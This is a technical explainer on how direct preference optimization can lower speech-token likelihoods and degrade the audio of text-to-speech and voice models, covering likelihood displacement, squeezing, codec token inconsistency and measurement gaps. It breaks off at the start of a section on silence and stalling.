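# How preference training can degrade speech output by lowering speech-token likelihoods

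## What are speech tokens, and what does preference training do to them?

A speech token is one code from a fixed vocabulary that stands for a slice of speech, typically a few hundredths of a second long. Many current voice models generate a sequence of these codes, much as a text model generates word pieces, and a second network turns the codes into sound. In preference training, a late stage in building these models, developers collect pairs of outputs for the same input, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response). They then adjust the model to increase the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

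Preference training often works well for speech, and the trained models skip fewer words and match a target voice more closely. It can also cause acoustic collapse, a severe loss of usable speech in which the model babbles, falls silent or loses its timbre. The usual training loss is a poor indicator of collapse because it depends only on the gap between two likelihoods and can keep improving while both fall.

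### One spoken reply, from network to waveform

Older voice assistants chain three systems: a speech recogniser transcribes the user's words, a text model composes an answer, and a text-to-speech system reads it aloud. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of spoken dialogue models, calls this design cascaded and contrasts it with end-to-end models, whose core language model takes in and produces speech representations directly. A single-stream voice model is an end-to-end model in which one network generates speech tokens, often interleaved with text tokens, in a single sequence.

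The company StepFun described such a model in *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025). Two tokenizers first convert the user's spoken question into codes. StepFun's "linguistic" tokenizer produces 16.7 codes a second from a vocabulary of 1,024, and its "semantic" tokenizer produces 25 a second from a vocabulary of 4,096. A 130-billion-parameter language model has all 5,120 codes in its vocabulary alongside ordinary text tokens. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampler draws one and adds it to the sequence that the model uses at the next step.

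The reply comes out in a 10:15 pattern of ten text tokens to fifteen audio tokens (six linguistic and nine semantic). Fifteen audio tokens cover only about 0.36 seconds of sound, while ten text tokens usually cover two or three seconds of speech, so the text runs well ahead of the audio. When the text runs out, speech tokens fill the remaining positions. Generating the text ahead of the audio seems to help factuality a good deal. When StepFun had GPT-4o judge answers from different versions, the 10:15 layout scored 0.67 for factuality and a version that produced only audio tokens scored 0.03.

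Generation stops when the model produces an end token. Like any other token, the end token has a probability at every step, so training can make it too likely, which cuts the speech off early, or too unlikely, which makes the speech run on. A separate network called the speech decoder turns the speech tokens into a waveform, both in single-stream models and in text-to-speech systems. In Step-Audio-AQAA, the decoder receives only the audio tokens, not the text. If the text tokens give a correct answer but the audio tokens don't match it, the speech won't match it either.

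Most of the direct evidence on preference training in speech comes from text-to-speech (TTS) models, which receive the words and a sample of the target voice and only have to speak the words. In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained two of these models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, updating only the network that generates speech tokens and keeping the waveform-generating parts fixed. Preference training could therefore change the sound only by changing which tokens the network generates and when it stops.

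### Tokens for words and tokens for sound

Speech tokens differ in the kind of information they carry. The survey *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) divides them into phonetic tokens and audio codec tokens. Developers make phonetic tokens by running speech through a network trained to represent or recognise it, then clustering the network's internal vectors. Each vector's cluster number is its token. These tokens closely follow the sounds of the language but lose much of the information specific to the speaker.

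Audio codec tokens come from data compression. An encoder compresses the waveform into tokens and a decoder reconstructs the waveform from them, so the tokens have to preserve the information needed for reconstruction. *Benchmarking Prosody Encoding in Discrete Speech Tokens* (2025) notes that this includes speaker identity and background noise. Many codecs use several tokens for each time step. In the common residual design, the first token holds most of the information and each later one encodes what is still missing.

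*Speaker-Disentangled Chunk-Wise Regression for Syllabic Tokenization* (2026) describes a trade-off between phonetic and acoustic tokens. Models built on phonetic tokens produce intelligible speech but lose fine acoustic detail, while acoustic tokens reproduce the audio faithfully but align only weakly with text. Hybrid tokenizers are designed to combine the strengths of both.

Names for speech tokens are inconsistent. Much of the literature calls phonetic tokens "semantic tokens", though they track speech sounds rather than meaning. StepFun uses "semantic" for the stream intended to carry acoustic characteristics, and it modelled that stream's tokenizer on CosyVoice's, which the survey lists as phonetic. The label on a token stream is therefore weak evidence of what the stream contains. The content is also hard to check. *Probing the phon* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026), a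 study of a widely used codec, describes the linguistic content of codec tokens as still poorly understood, and notes that one Mimi token covers 80 milliseconds and can span several speech sounds. With most real tokenizers, wrong words and a wrong or damaged voice can occur together, although one would expect the first to come from wrong phonetic tokens and the second from wrong acoustic tokens.

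### Likelihood, summed and per token

The likelihood of a whole utterance is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens in turn. Products of hundreds of small numbers are unwieldy, so researchers take natural logarithms and add:

$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{j=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with its current parameters $\theta$, $x$ is the input, $y$ is the token sequence, $|y|$ is its length, and $y_{<j}$ denotes the tokens before position $j$. To score an existing recording, a researcher feeds its tokens through the model and reads off the probability of each one, without generating anything. Scoring the same sequence at every checkpoint shows how its likelihood changes during training.

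Suppose an utterance has four tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. Their natural logarithms, measured in nats, are −0.69, −1.61, −3.00 and −2.30, which add up to −7.60. Dividing by four gives an average of −1.90 nats per token, the same as if each token had a probability of about 0.15.

For real models the figures are lower. Vu and colleagues found that CosyVoice, before any preference training, averaged −2.51 nats per token on its own samples and −2.73 on human recordings, while GPT-SoVITS averaged −4.88 and −5.52 respectively. The two models represent tokens differently, so these averages can't be used to rank them. A low value is not necessarily a fault, because any sentence can be read well in many ways and the model has to spread probability over all of them.

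The training loss usually depends on a sequence's total log-likelihood, but tables often report the average per token, which can make a large change to a long sequence look small. Ten seconds of speech at 25 tokens a second is 250 tokens, so a shift of 0.1 nats per token changes the sequence's log-likelihood by 25 nats.

### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, is the method behind most of the speech work. For one preference pair the loss is

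$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally of the model as it stood before preference training. Each fraction therefore compares the likelihood of a response now with its likelihood at the start. The difference in the square brackets is the margin. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ (beta) sets how much a given margin counts.

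The formula comes from reinforcement learning. The older procedure fits a reward model to people's preferences, then trains the main model to produce high-reward responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. DPO starts from the same goal and assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that one response is preferred to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Under that assumption, beta times the log-ratio can replace the reward, so there is no need to train a reward model.

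At the first step the model and its reference are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the chosen response has gained 5 nats and the rejected one has lost 15, for a margin of 20. With beta at 0.1 the loss is now 0.13, and this pair has lost most of its effect on training. With beta at 0.01 the same margin leaves the loss at 0.60, and reaching 0.13 would take a margin of 200 nats. A smaller beta therefore permits larger drift. Published speech recipes use both values. *EmpDPO* (2026), which teaches a TTS model to stress marked words, sets beta to 0.1, while the example in NVIDIA's developer documentation page *Magpie-TTS Preference Optimization* sets it to 0.01.

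### How a speech preference pair comes about

Asking listeners to compare thousands of clips is slow, so most recipes use other models to compare them. In *Koel-TTS*, for example, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2025) assembled 58,000 pairs of a text and a voice sample. Most of the texts were ordinary transcripts, but 800 were deliberately awkward, full of repeated words and alliteration, and each of these was paired with ten different voices. Their TTS model produced six readings of each pair by random sampling.

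A speech recogniser then transcribed each reading, and the researchers computed its character error rate (CER), the share of characters that differ from the intended text. A speaker-verification model scored how closely the voice matched the sample. An illustration in the paper has three readings with these scores:

| Reading | CER | Speaker similarity | Role in the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.80 | chosen |
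| B | 0.01 | 0.79 | unused |
| C | 0.05 | 0.70 | rejected |

These three readings are easy to rank because A beats B and B beats C on both scores, but the scores often conflict. A fourth reading with a CER of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.83 would be less accurate than A but closer to the voice, so neither would dominate the other. Hussain and colleagues handle such conflicts with Pareto ranking. They set aside all the readings that no other reading dominates, rank those by CER and then by similarity, and repeat with the rest. The top reading becomes the chosen response and the bottom one the rejected response. They discard the pair if the chosen reading is worse than the rejected one on either score.

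Other teams use slightly different rules to select pairs. NVIDIA drops any pair whose chosen reading has a CER above 0.01, so that the model does not learn from readings that are merely less bad than the alternative. *JoyVoice* (2025) has the simplest rule, pairing every reading that has no character errors (chosen) with every reading that has at least one (rejected). *MimicLM* (2026) sets a limit for the rejected readings too, excluding any with a word error rate above 60 per cent. *AlignDPO* (2026) keeps a pair only if two independent recognisers agree about it, a sensible guard against mistaking a recogniser's error for an error in the speech.

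*Breaking the Quality–Intelligibility Trade-off in Streaming Target Speaker Extraction* (2026) tested how the ranking criterion affects DPO in a related task, extracting one person's voice from a mixture. It ranked the same candidate outputs by three criteria and trained on each ranking separately. Depending on the criterion, DPO either reached a good balance or only raised the score used for ranking.

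### What the measures register

The instruments that build the pairs usually also grade the trained model, so their gaps matter twice.

Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words in a recogniser's transcript, divided by the number of words in the intended text. If the text is "the train leaves at nine tonight" and the recogniser transcribes it as "the train leaves at night", one substitution and one deletion in six words give a WER of 33 per cent. Insertions count too, so a model that adds many extra words can exceed 100 per cent. Some papers average the rate over utterances and others pool all the words first, so their results are not interchangeable. The recogniser's own mistakes also count towards WER, and WER measures almost nothing about delivery. *No Verifiable Reward For Prosody* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on transcription-based rewards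 lowered error rates but flattened the speech into an unnatural monotone.

Speaker similarity (SIM) is the cosine of the angle between two vectors that a speaker-verification network computes, one from the generated audio and one from a reference recording of the target voice. It gives little information about the words. Its values depend on the network used. Vu and colleagues use ERes2Net and *EmpDPO* uses a network built on WavLM, so the same score may not mean the same degree of likeness in both papers.

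NISQA and UTMOS are neural networks that estimate a mean opinion score, the average quality rating listeners would give a clip. Neither needs a reference recording, so it is practical to run them on every sample, and *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback* (2025) uses UTMOS to rank candidates for DPO. But neither compares the audio with the intended text, so clean, pleasant speech can still score well when the words are wrong. In *Voxtral TTS* (2026), the report on a multilingual speech model, DPO improved both WER and UTMOS in eight of nine languages. In the ninth, Hindi, UTMOS rose from 3.43 to 3.56 while WER worsened from 3.39 to 4.99 per cent.

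In a more extreme case, one of Vu and colleagues' DPO runs raised CosyVoice's WER from 3.9 to 29.8 per cent, yet its NISQA score was still 4.12. The human recordings in the same comparison scored 4.15.

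## Why can the loss improve while the preferred speech becomes less likely?

The DPO loss falls whenever the rejected response loses more likelihood than the chosen one, even if both lose. The chosen response can become less likely even though every training step pushes its likelihood up, because both responses' likelihoods depend on the same model parameters. Researchers have developed and tested this explanation mainly on text models.

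### What the gradient pushes on

Write $\Delta$ for the margin, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$, the chain rule supplies a factor of $\beta$, and the reference model's terms drop out because that model is frozen. Let $g^+$ be the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood and $g^-$ that of the rejected one's. The gradient of the loss is therefore

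$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-c\,(g^+-g^-),\qquad c=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

Since $c$ is always positive, gradient descent pushes the chosen log-likelihood up and the rejected one down, with equal weight. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) points out that this controls the margin between the two but does not constrain either likelihood on its own.

Suppose that beta is 0.1 and that both responses start with a log-likelihood of −100. The margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. After some training the chosen response stands at −120 and the rejected one at −160. Relative to the reference model they have lost 20 and 60 nats, so the margin is 40, beta times the margin is 4, and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-4})$, or 0.018. Yet the chosen sequence is now $e^{-20}$ times as likely as before, about two billionths of its original probability. Other outcomes give exactly the same loss:

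| Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 (start) | −100 (start) | 0 | 0.693 |
| −80 | −120 | 40 | 0.018 |
| −100 | −140 | 40 | 0.018 |
| −120 | −160 | 40 | 0.018 |

In the last three rows the weight $c$ has dropped from 0.05 to 0.0018, so the pair now hardly affects training. No term in the loss pulls the chosen response back towards −100.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern in GPT-2 Medium, a small text model, trained on 100 pairs of chatbot replies. Between the first and the thousandth pass through the data, the average chosen log-likelihood fell from −247.2 to −308.3 and the rejected one from −258.9 to −436.9, so the gap between them grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats. A thousand passes is far more than usual, but more than half of the drop in the chosen log-likelihood had happened by the hundredth. *Displacement-Resistant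 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero.

### Why the upward push can fail

A small training step of size $\eta$ on one pair changes the chosen log-likelihood by approximately

$$\eta\,c\,\big(\|g^+\|^2-\langle g^+,g^-\rangle\big)$$

The first term directly raises the likelihood of the chosen response and is never negative. The second is a side effect of lowering the likelihood of the rejected response. If the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way, $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ is positive and the second term lowers the likelihood of the chosen response too. That likelihood falls overall when the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$.

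The preferred speech can become less likely only when the model's outputs depend on shared parameters. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If responses are one token long and training can move every logit independently, a DPO step raises the chosen token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount and leaves the others alone, so the chosen token's probability rises. The same is true of longer responses if every context has its own logits. The updates cancel wherever the two responses begin with the same tokens, and after the responses diverge, they use different logits.

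Real language models compute their logits from a hidden state, a vector that the network builds from the input and the tokens so far. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden state. Changing the hidden state therefore changes every logit at once.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, two-dimensional vectors and a hidden state of about (1.5, 0). The logits are 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which give the probabilities below.

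| Token | Vector | Probability | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | (1, 0.2) | 0.45 | −0.04 |
| Rejected | (1, 0) | 0.45 | −0.08 |
| Third | (0, 3) | 0.10 | +0.52 |

If the token vectors stay fixed and training moves only the hidden state, the gap widens fastest in the direction of the chosen vector minus the rejected one, (0, 0.2). The large first coordinates cancel because they are equal, so the two tokens differ only in their small second coordinates. The third token's second coordinate is fifteen times the chosen token's.

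We get the rate of change of each log-probability by subtracting the probability-weighted average of the three vectors, (0.9, 0.39), from the token's own vector and taking the inner product of the result with (0, 0.2). For the chosen token, this is (0.1, −0.19) · (0, 0.2), or −0.038. The rate is −0.078 for the rejected token and +0.522 for the third token. The loss improves because the chosen token's log-probability falls more slowly than the rejected token's, but both tokens become less likely while the third, which is not in the pair, becomes more likely.

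The direction stays the same as training continues. When the hidden state reaches (1.5, 1), the chosen token's probability is 0.18, the rejected token's is 0.15 and the third token's is 0.67. With beta at 0.1, the loss has fallen only from 0.693 to 0.683.

This result depends partly on keeping the token vectors fixed. If they are also trained, the chosen token's rate gains a positive term equal to the squared length of the hidden state times $1-\pi(y^+)+\pi(y^-)$. That term is about 2.3 here, more than enough to reverse the fall if the hidden state and the token vectors move equally freely. In a large network, each training step also adjusts all the layers that produce the hidden state, so the hidden state can move much further than the token vectors. The example shows that displacement is possible, but experiments are needed to determine how often it occurs.

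### Benign and catastrophic displacement

The usual name for this phenomenon, likelihood displacement, comes from *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024), which defines it as a fall in both the preference loss and the average log-likelihood of the chosen responses during training. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely. The displacement is benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

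Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, many training pairs or tokens, or the supervised training that normally precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues' simplest experiment removes most of these factors. They trained models of one to eight billion parameters on a single prompt. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the answers were one token long. The drops shown below are the largest during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

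| Model | Preference | Probability of chosen token | Notable gainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | a form of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | forms of "No", but also "yes", "Yeah" |

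The largest fall in probability was harmless, because "Yes" lost its probability to variants such as "yes". Gemma's fall was much smaller, but some of the probability went to answers with the opposite meaning. The size of a fall therefore doesn't reliably show how harmful it is. Displacement also appeared in models that skipped the supervised stage and in models trained with IPO, a related preference loss.

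To explain these results, Razin and colleagues treat every hidden state as a set of numbers that training can move freely, and they follow training in infinitely small steps. For one-token responses, the chosen log-probability falls faster, or rises more slowly, the larger this sum is:

$$\langle W_{+},W_{-}\rangle+\sum_{z}\pi_\theta(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{+}-W_{-}\rangle$$

Here $W_+$ and $W_-$ are the vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens, and $z$ runs over the other tokens. The first part measures how similar these two vectors are. The second part grows when the vectors of already probable tokens point in the direction of $W_+ - W_-$. In the three-token example, the two parts sum to 1.06, just above the 1.02 that the upward terms contribute when the token vectors are fixed.

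The same alignment determines which tokens gain probability. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, and the result can point in a direction unrelated to "No". Because token vectors encode meaning, that direction can favour an unrelated or opposite word.

### Which pairs cause it

For responses of many tokens, the hidden states at every position matter too. Razin and colleagues condense their effect into the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected response. Then

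$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H^+,H^-\rangle-\|H^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the earlier condition for a fall in likelihood, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. If $H^+$ is (3, 1) and $H^-$ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If $H^-$ is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4, and the theory predicts less displacement. The full theorem also contains some coefficients, which Razin and colleagues all set to one in the score after finding that they were mostly positive in real models.

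They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a public set of text preferences in which GPT-4 judged answers from different models. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. Ranking the groups by CHES gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on high-scoring pairs severely lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses, while training on low-scoring pairs raised it. Two other measures failed to predict the falls: edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one token sequence into the other, and the similarity of the final hidden states alone. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several papers attribute the falls to similar pairs but measure similarity differently. The UltraFeedback results suggest that the choice matters a good deal.

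In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers sampled from the models themselves. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the likelihood of one refusal to raise that of another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5 to 54.8. Training only on the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores prevented the drop. Adding a likelihood term also prevented it, but filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more.

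*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2025) shows how similar the two answers in an ordinary preference pair can be. In one UltraFeedback pair, the chosen answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler", and the rejected answer only leaves out "the protagonist" and "a". In another, both answers are "Female." An identical pair is harmless because its two gradients cancel, but a nearly identical pair closely fits the conditions for displacement.

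Yang and colleagues also found that $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ was positive for 71.4 per cent of the test pairs in Llama 3-8B before DPO. In those pairs, lowering the likelihood of the rejected response also pushes down the likelihood of the chosen one. The chosen response becomes less likely overall only if this effect is larger than the direct increase from training, so 71.4 per cent is not an estimate of how many chosen responses fall. After DPO, the average likelihood of chosen responses did fall on the test data, so displacement is not limited to the training examples.

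Pairs also affect one another. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) took one training step on a single pair. The chosen response and a response similar in meaning became more likely, the rejected response became less likely, and the probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed. When they took a step on many pairs together, many of the chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to correlations between responses, which cause an update for one pair to change the probabilities of responses in another.

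The single-pair result does not contradict the findings of Razin and colleagues, who followed whole training runs and often used answers that were close in meaning. Their theory also covers the spillover from one pair to another. For one-token responses, training on a second pair usually lowers the probability of the first pair's chosen token if that token is the rejected one in the second pair. It can also do so when the pairs share no tokens, if the model already assigns a higher probability to the second pair's chosen token than to its rejected one in the first pair's context.

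Some loss of likelihood is unavoidable for a simpler reason. *MaPPO* (2025) relays an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that rests on an identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so any change to the model lowers the average log-likelihood of new samples from the old model. The identity constrains only this average, so better samples can become more likely if worse ones become sufficiently less likely. *MaPPO* reports that DPO inevitably makes the chosen response less likely, which is too strong a conclusion for pairs in which the reference model produced both responses. The conclusion holds when the chosen responses are themselves typical samples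 of the reference model.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, focus on what happens when training pushes down the rejected response. Lowering one token's log-probability through a softmax raises the logit of every other token in proportion to its own current probability. The most probable token's logit rises the most, and less probable tokens can lose probability even though training doesn't push on them directly. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, and it is strongest when the rejected token is already improbable and the model's distribution is sharply peaked.

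The table below works through one step of size 1 on four tokens, with logits that move independently.

| Token | Before | After pushing only the rejected token down | After pushing both tokens, as in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Chosen | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Other | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The chosen token loses over a third of its probability to the favourite under the downward push alone, but its probability more than doubles when both pushes apply. Razin and colleagues base their objection on this effect, proving that if the hidden state is fixed and only the token vectors train, the chosen token of a single pair never loses probability, because the upward push always outweighs the squeeze. They conclude that squeezing cannot be the whole cause of displacement and that the movement of hidden states must contribute.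 Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that the two pushes interact in more complicated ways in real sequences and leave a detailed analysis to later work.

Their measurements are useful whichever explanation is right. They ran DPO on several small text models with 5,000 pairs and tracked the likelihood of many responses for 500 of the prompts. The chosen answers, the rejected answers, and rephrasings of both all became less likely. Rephrasings of the chosen answer lost likelihood faster than the answer itself, and rephrasings of the rejected answer lost it more slowly than the original, as one would expect if pushing an answer's likelihood up or down also moves the likelihood of similar text in the same direction.

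To find where the missing probability went, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model rated most likely at each position in the chosen answers. The total rose from −113 to −63 within eight passes through the data. The model had become much more certain of its top choices, but those tokens may not form a good answer. They suggest that this increased certainty could explain why some models repeat phrases after training, though they did not test the link directly.

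To test the role of improbable rejected responses, one experiment gave a model supervised training on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable. During DPO, the likelihoods of other responses then fell more slowly than in the baseline, and the model's favoured tokens gained less. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to the baseline's 69 per cent of the time, and Claude did so 60 per cent of the time. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that combine images and text, similarly traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well, whose gradient stays disproportionately large even though their loss is small. On that view, the problem comes from an unregulated push on the rejected response and is not inherent in preference training.

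### Carrying the argument over to speech tokens

The algebra of the loss is the same for speech tokens as for text, because the loss depends only on probabilities, and researchers have recorded falling likelihoods in TTS models too. The cause is less certain for speech. Razin and colleagues, Ren and Sutherland, Yang and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all ran their experiments on text, so applying their findings to speech tokens remains an inference until someone repeats their measurements on them.

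Speech may differ from text partly because a tokenizer that clusters short slices of speech can give different codes to almost the same sound, and a model may well learn similar vectors for those codes. A preference pair that sets one such code against another should then produce strong displacement. Some of it could be benign, like "Yes" losing probability to "yes" in text, because a listener would not notice the change. A researcher could check this by listing the codes that gain probability during DPO and running them through the speech decoder.

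CHES scores for speech pairs would show whether hidden-state similarity also predicts displacement in speech. The two readings in a pair usually have the same text and target voice, which could make their hidden states similar even where their codes differ. Edit distance between the code sequences would be easier to compute, but it did not predict displacement in text. In Razin and colleagues' text data, pairs with a longer rejected response tended to have higher CHES scores when the scores were not corrected for length. Rejected readings that repeat words or babble are longer than clean ones, and those that stop early are shorter, so uncorrected scores could partly reflect the type of error.

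Squeezing should be weak at first in many speech recipes, because they sample both readings from the model they go on to train, so the rejected reading is usually not very improbable at the start. The effect could grow as training makes that reading less likely while the pairs stay the same. Ren and Sutherland's measurement is easy to apply to speech. It scores a fixed probe at each checkpoint and records the log-probability of the model's most likely token at every position, alongside that of the probe's own tokens.

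In single-stream voice models, text and speech tokens pass through the same layers, so training on a pair where one answer is preferred for its wording also changes the hidden states that produce the speech logits. Speech tokens could therefore lose likelihood even when the preference had nothing to do with sound, a problem TTS models mostly avoid. A developer could estimate this risk before training by computing the inner products between text-token and speech-token gradients on a sample of pairs, much as Yang and colleagues did for chosen and rejected text.

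## What happens to the audio when speech tokens lose probability?

Lower token probabilities affect the audio only by changing which tokens the model samples. Benign displacement is therefore inaudible, but the audio gets worse when the lost probability goes to tokens that encode the wrong sound, prolong a silence or form combinations that the speech decoder can't handle.

There is little evidence for the whole chain from preference loss to token probabilities to audible faults. Vu and colleagues measured both likelihood and speech quality but did not report durations, silences or repetitions. The most detailed study of a single fault looked at speech that fails to stop. In that study, the fault appeared before preference training, and preference training largely fixed it.

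### One judgement for hundreds of tokens

A ten-second recording may take 250 speech tokens, compared with about 40 text tokens for its transcript, but a preference pair provides only one judgement for the whole recording. If the rejected recording has one mispronounced word lasting 0.4 seconds, only ten of its tokens encode the error, but DPO pushes down the log-likelihood of all 250 with equal weight.

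The other 240 tokens would not lose probability if the chosen reading had the same tokens in the same contexts, because the increase from the chosen reading would cancel the decrease from the rejected one. Text answers with the same wording share their tokens, but two readings of one sentence probably share few, since timing and pitch vary and the contexts diverge early.

Readings can also differ greatly in length. Suppose the chosen reading has 50 tokens and the rejected one runs on for 500. Lowering the log-probability of every token by 0.1 nats lowers the chosen reading's total by 5 nats and the rejected one's by 50, which widens the margin between them by 45 nats. The model can therefore reduce the loss by making speech tokens less likely in general, without learning when to stop.

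Speech tokens are also more ambiguous than text tokens. A text tokenizer normally gives a word the same tokens whatever surrounds it. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether audio codecs do the same for sound. They cut 0.2-second segments from recordings, tokenized each segment both alone and as part of the full recording, and counted how many tokens matched. All four codecs below use eight tokens per time step, each from its own vocabulary, or codebook.

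| Codec | Matching codes, all eight codebooks | Matching codes, first three codebooks |
|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 40.5% | 61.5% |
| DAC | 39.1% | 48.4% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 14.7% | 26.9% |
| FunCodec | 6.9% | 16.4% |

Segments of 0.3 and 0.4 seconds gave the same pattern. The later codebooks, which carry finer acoustic detail, were the least consistent. Liu and colleagues argue that a model trained on such codes has to spread its probability over many alternatives, and they attribute skipped and repeated words to this uncertainty. When they trained a codec to produce more consistent codes, a TTS model built on it made fewer word errors and matched the target voice more closely.

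When codes are this ambiguous, even a large displacement can be harmless. Suppose eight interchangeable codes each have a probability of 0.12, and DPO lowers one to 0.01 while the other seven gain the probability it loses. That code's log-probability has fallen by 2.5 nats, but a listener would hear no difference.

A tiny fall in the probability of good speech tokens can do serious harm, because each sampled token becomes part of the context for all later ones. Suppose the model has a 0.01 per cent chance at each step of sampling a token so odd that it never recovers. About 2.5 per cent of 250-token utterances would fail. If the chance rises to 0.1 per cent, about 22 per cent would fail, even though the log-probability of each good token has fallen by only about 0.001 nats.

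### Wrong words and loops

Babbling can mean skipped words, invented words or a repeated phrase. The immediate cause is a run of wrong content tokens, often because the model has lost track of its position in the text. A decoder-only TTS model has no separate component for tracking that position. It relies on attention heads, the parts of the network that select which earlier tokens to use at each step.

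*AlignDPO* found that only three of a model's 336 attention heads moved steadily through the text as the speech progressed. It scored how far these heads strayed from a left-to-right path during generation, with lower scores meaning better alignment, and counted the utterances that a detector flagged for skipped, repeated or invented words.

| Model | Misalignment score | Utterances flagged |
|---|---|---|
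| Before preference training | 2.67 | 29.8% |
| With attention sharpened by supervised training | 2.12 | 28.6% |
| After DPO | 1.70 | 15.0% |
| After DPO with an added alignment term | 1.13 | 11.3% |

The link between misalignment and wrong words has therefore been observed in speech. The idea that falling token probabilities could loosen the alignment is only an inference, and in this experiment DPO tightened it. The model in the second row shows that confident attention isn't enough, because its heads focused as narrowly as any in the study but often on the wrong part of the text.

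On fixed recordings, the model's attention maps before and after DPO were almost identical, with a correlation above 0.999. A clear difference appeared only when each version generated its own speech. Tests on fixed recordings could miss this kind of change, so developers also need to test newly generated audio.

Loops could also arise if training concentrates probability on a few tokens, as Ren and Sutherland suggested for repeated phrases in text. Their idea is untested, and applying it to speech is an inference.

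The collapse in Vu and colleagues' experiment is consistent with babbling but doesn't prove it. With beta at 0.01, DPO raised CosyVoice's WER from 4.3 to 63.0 per cent on SEED-TTS Eval, a common test set. They averaged the error rate over utterances, so most sentences could have had many wrong words, or a fifth could have looped badly enough to score 300 per cent while the rest were nearly clean. Separate counts of insertions, deletions and substitutions would help distinguish these cases.

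### Silence, stalling and speech that does not end

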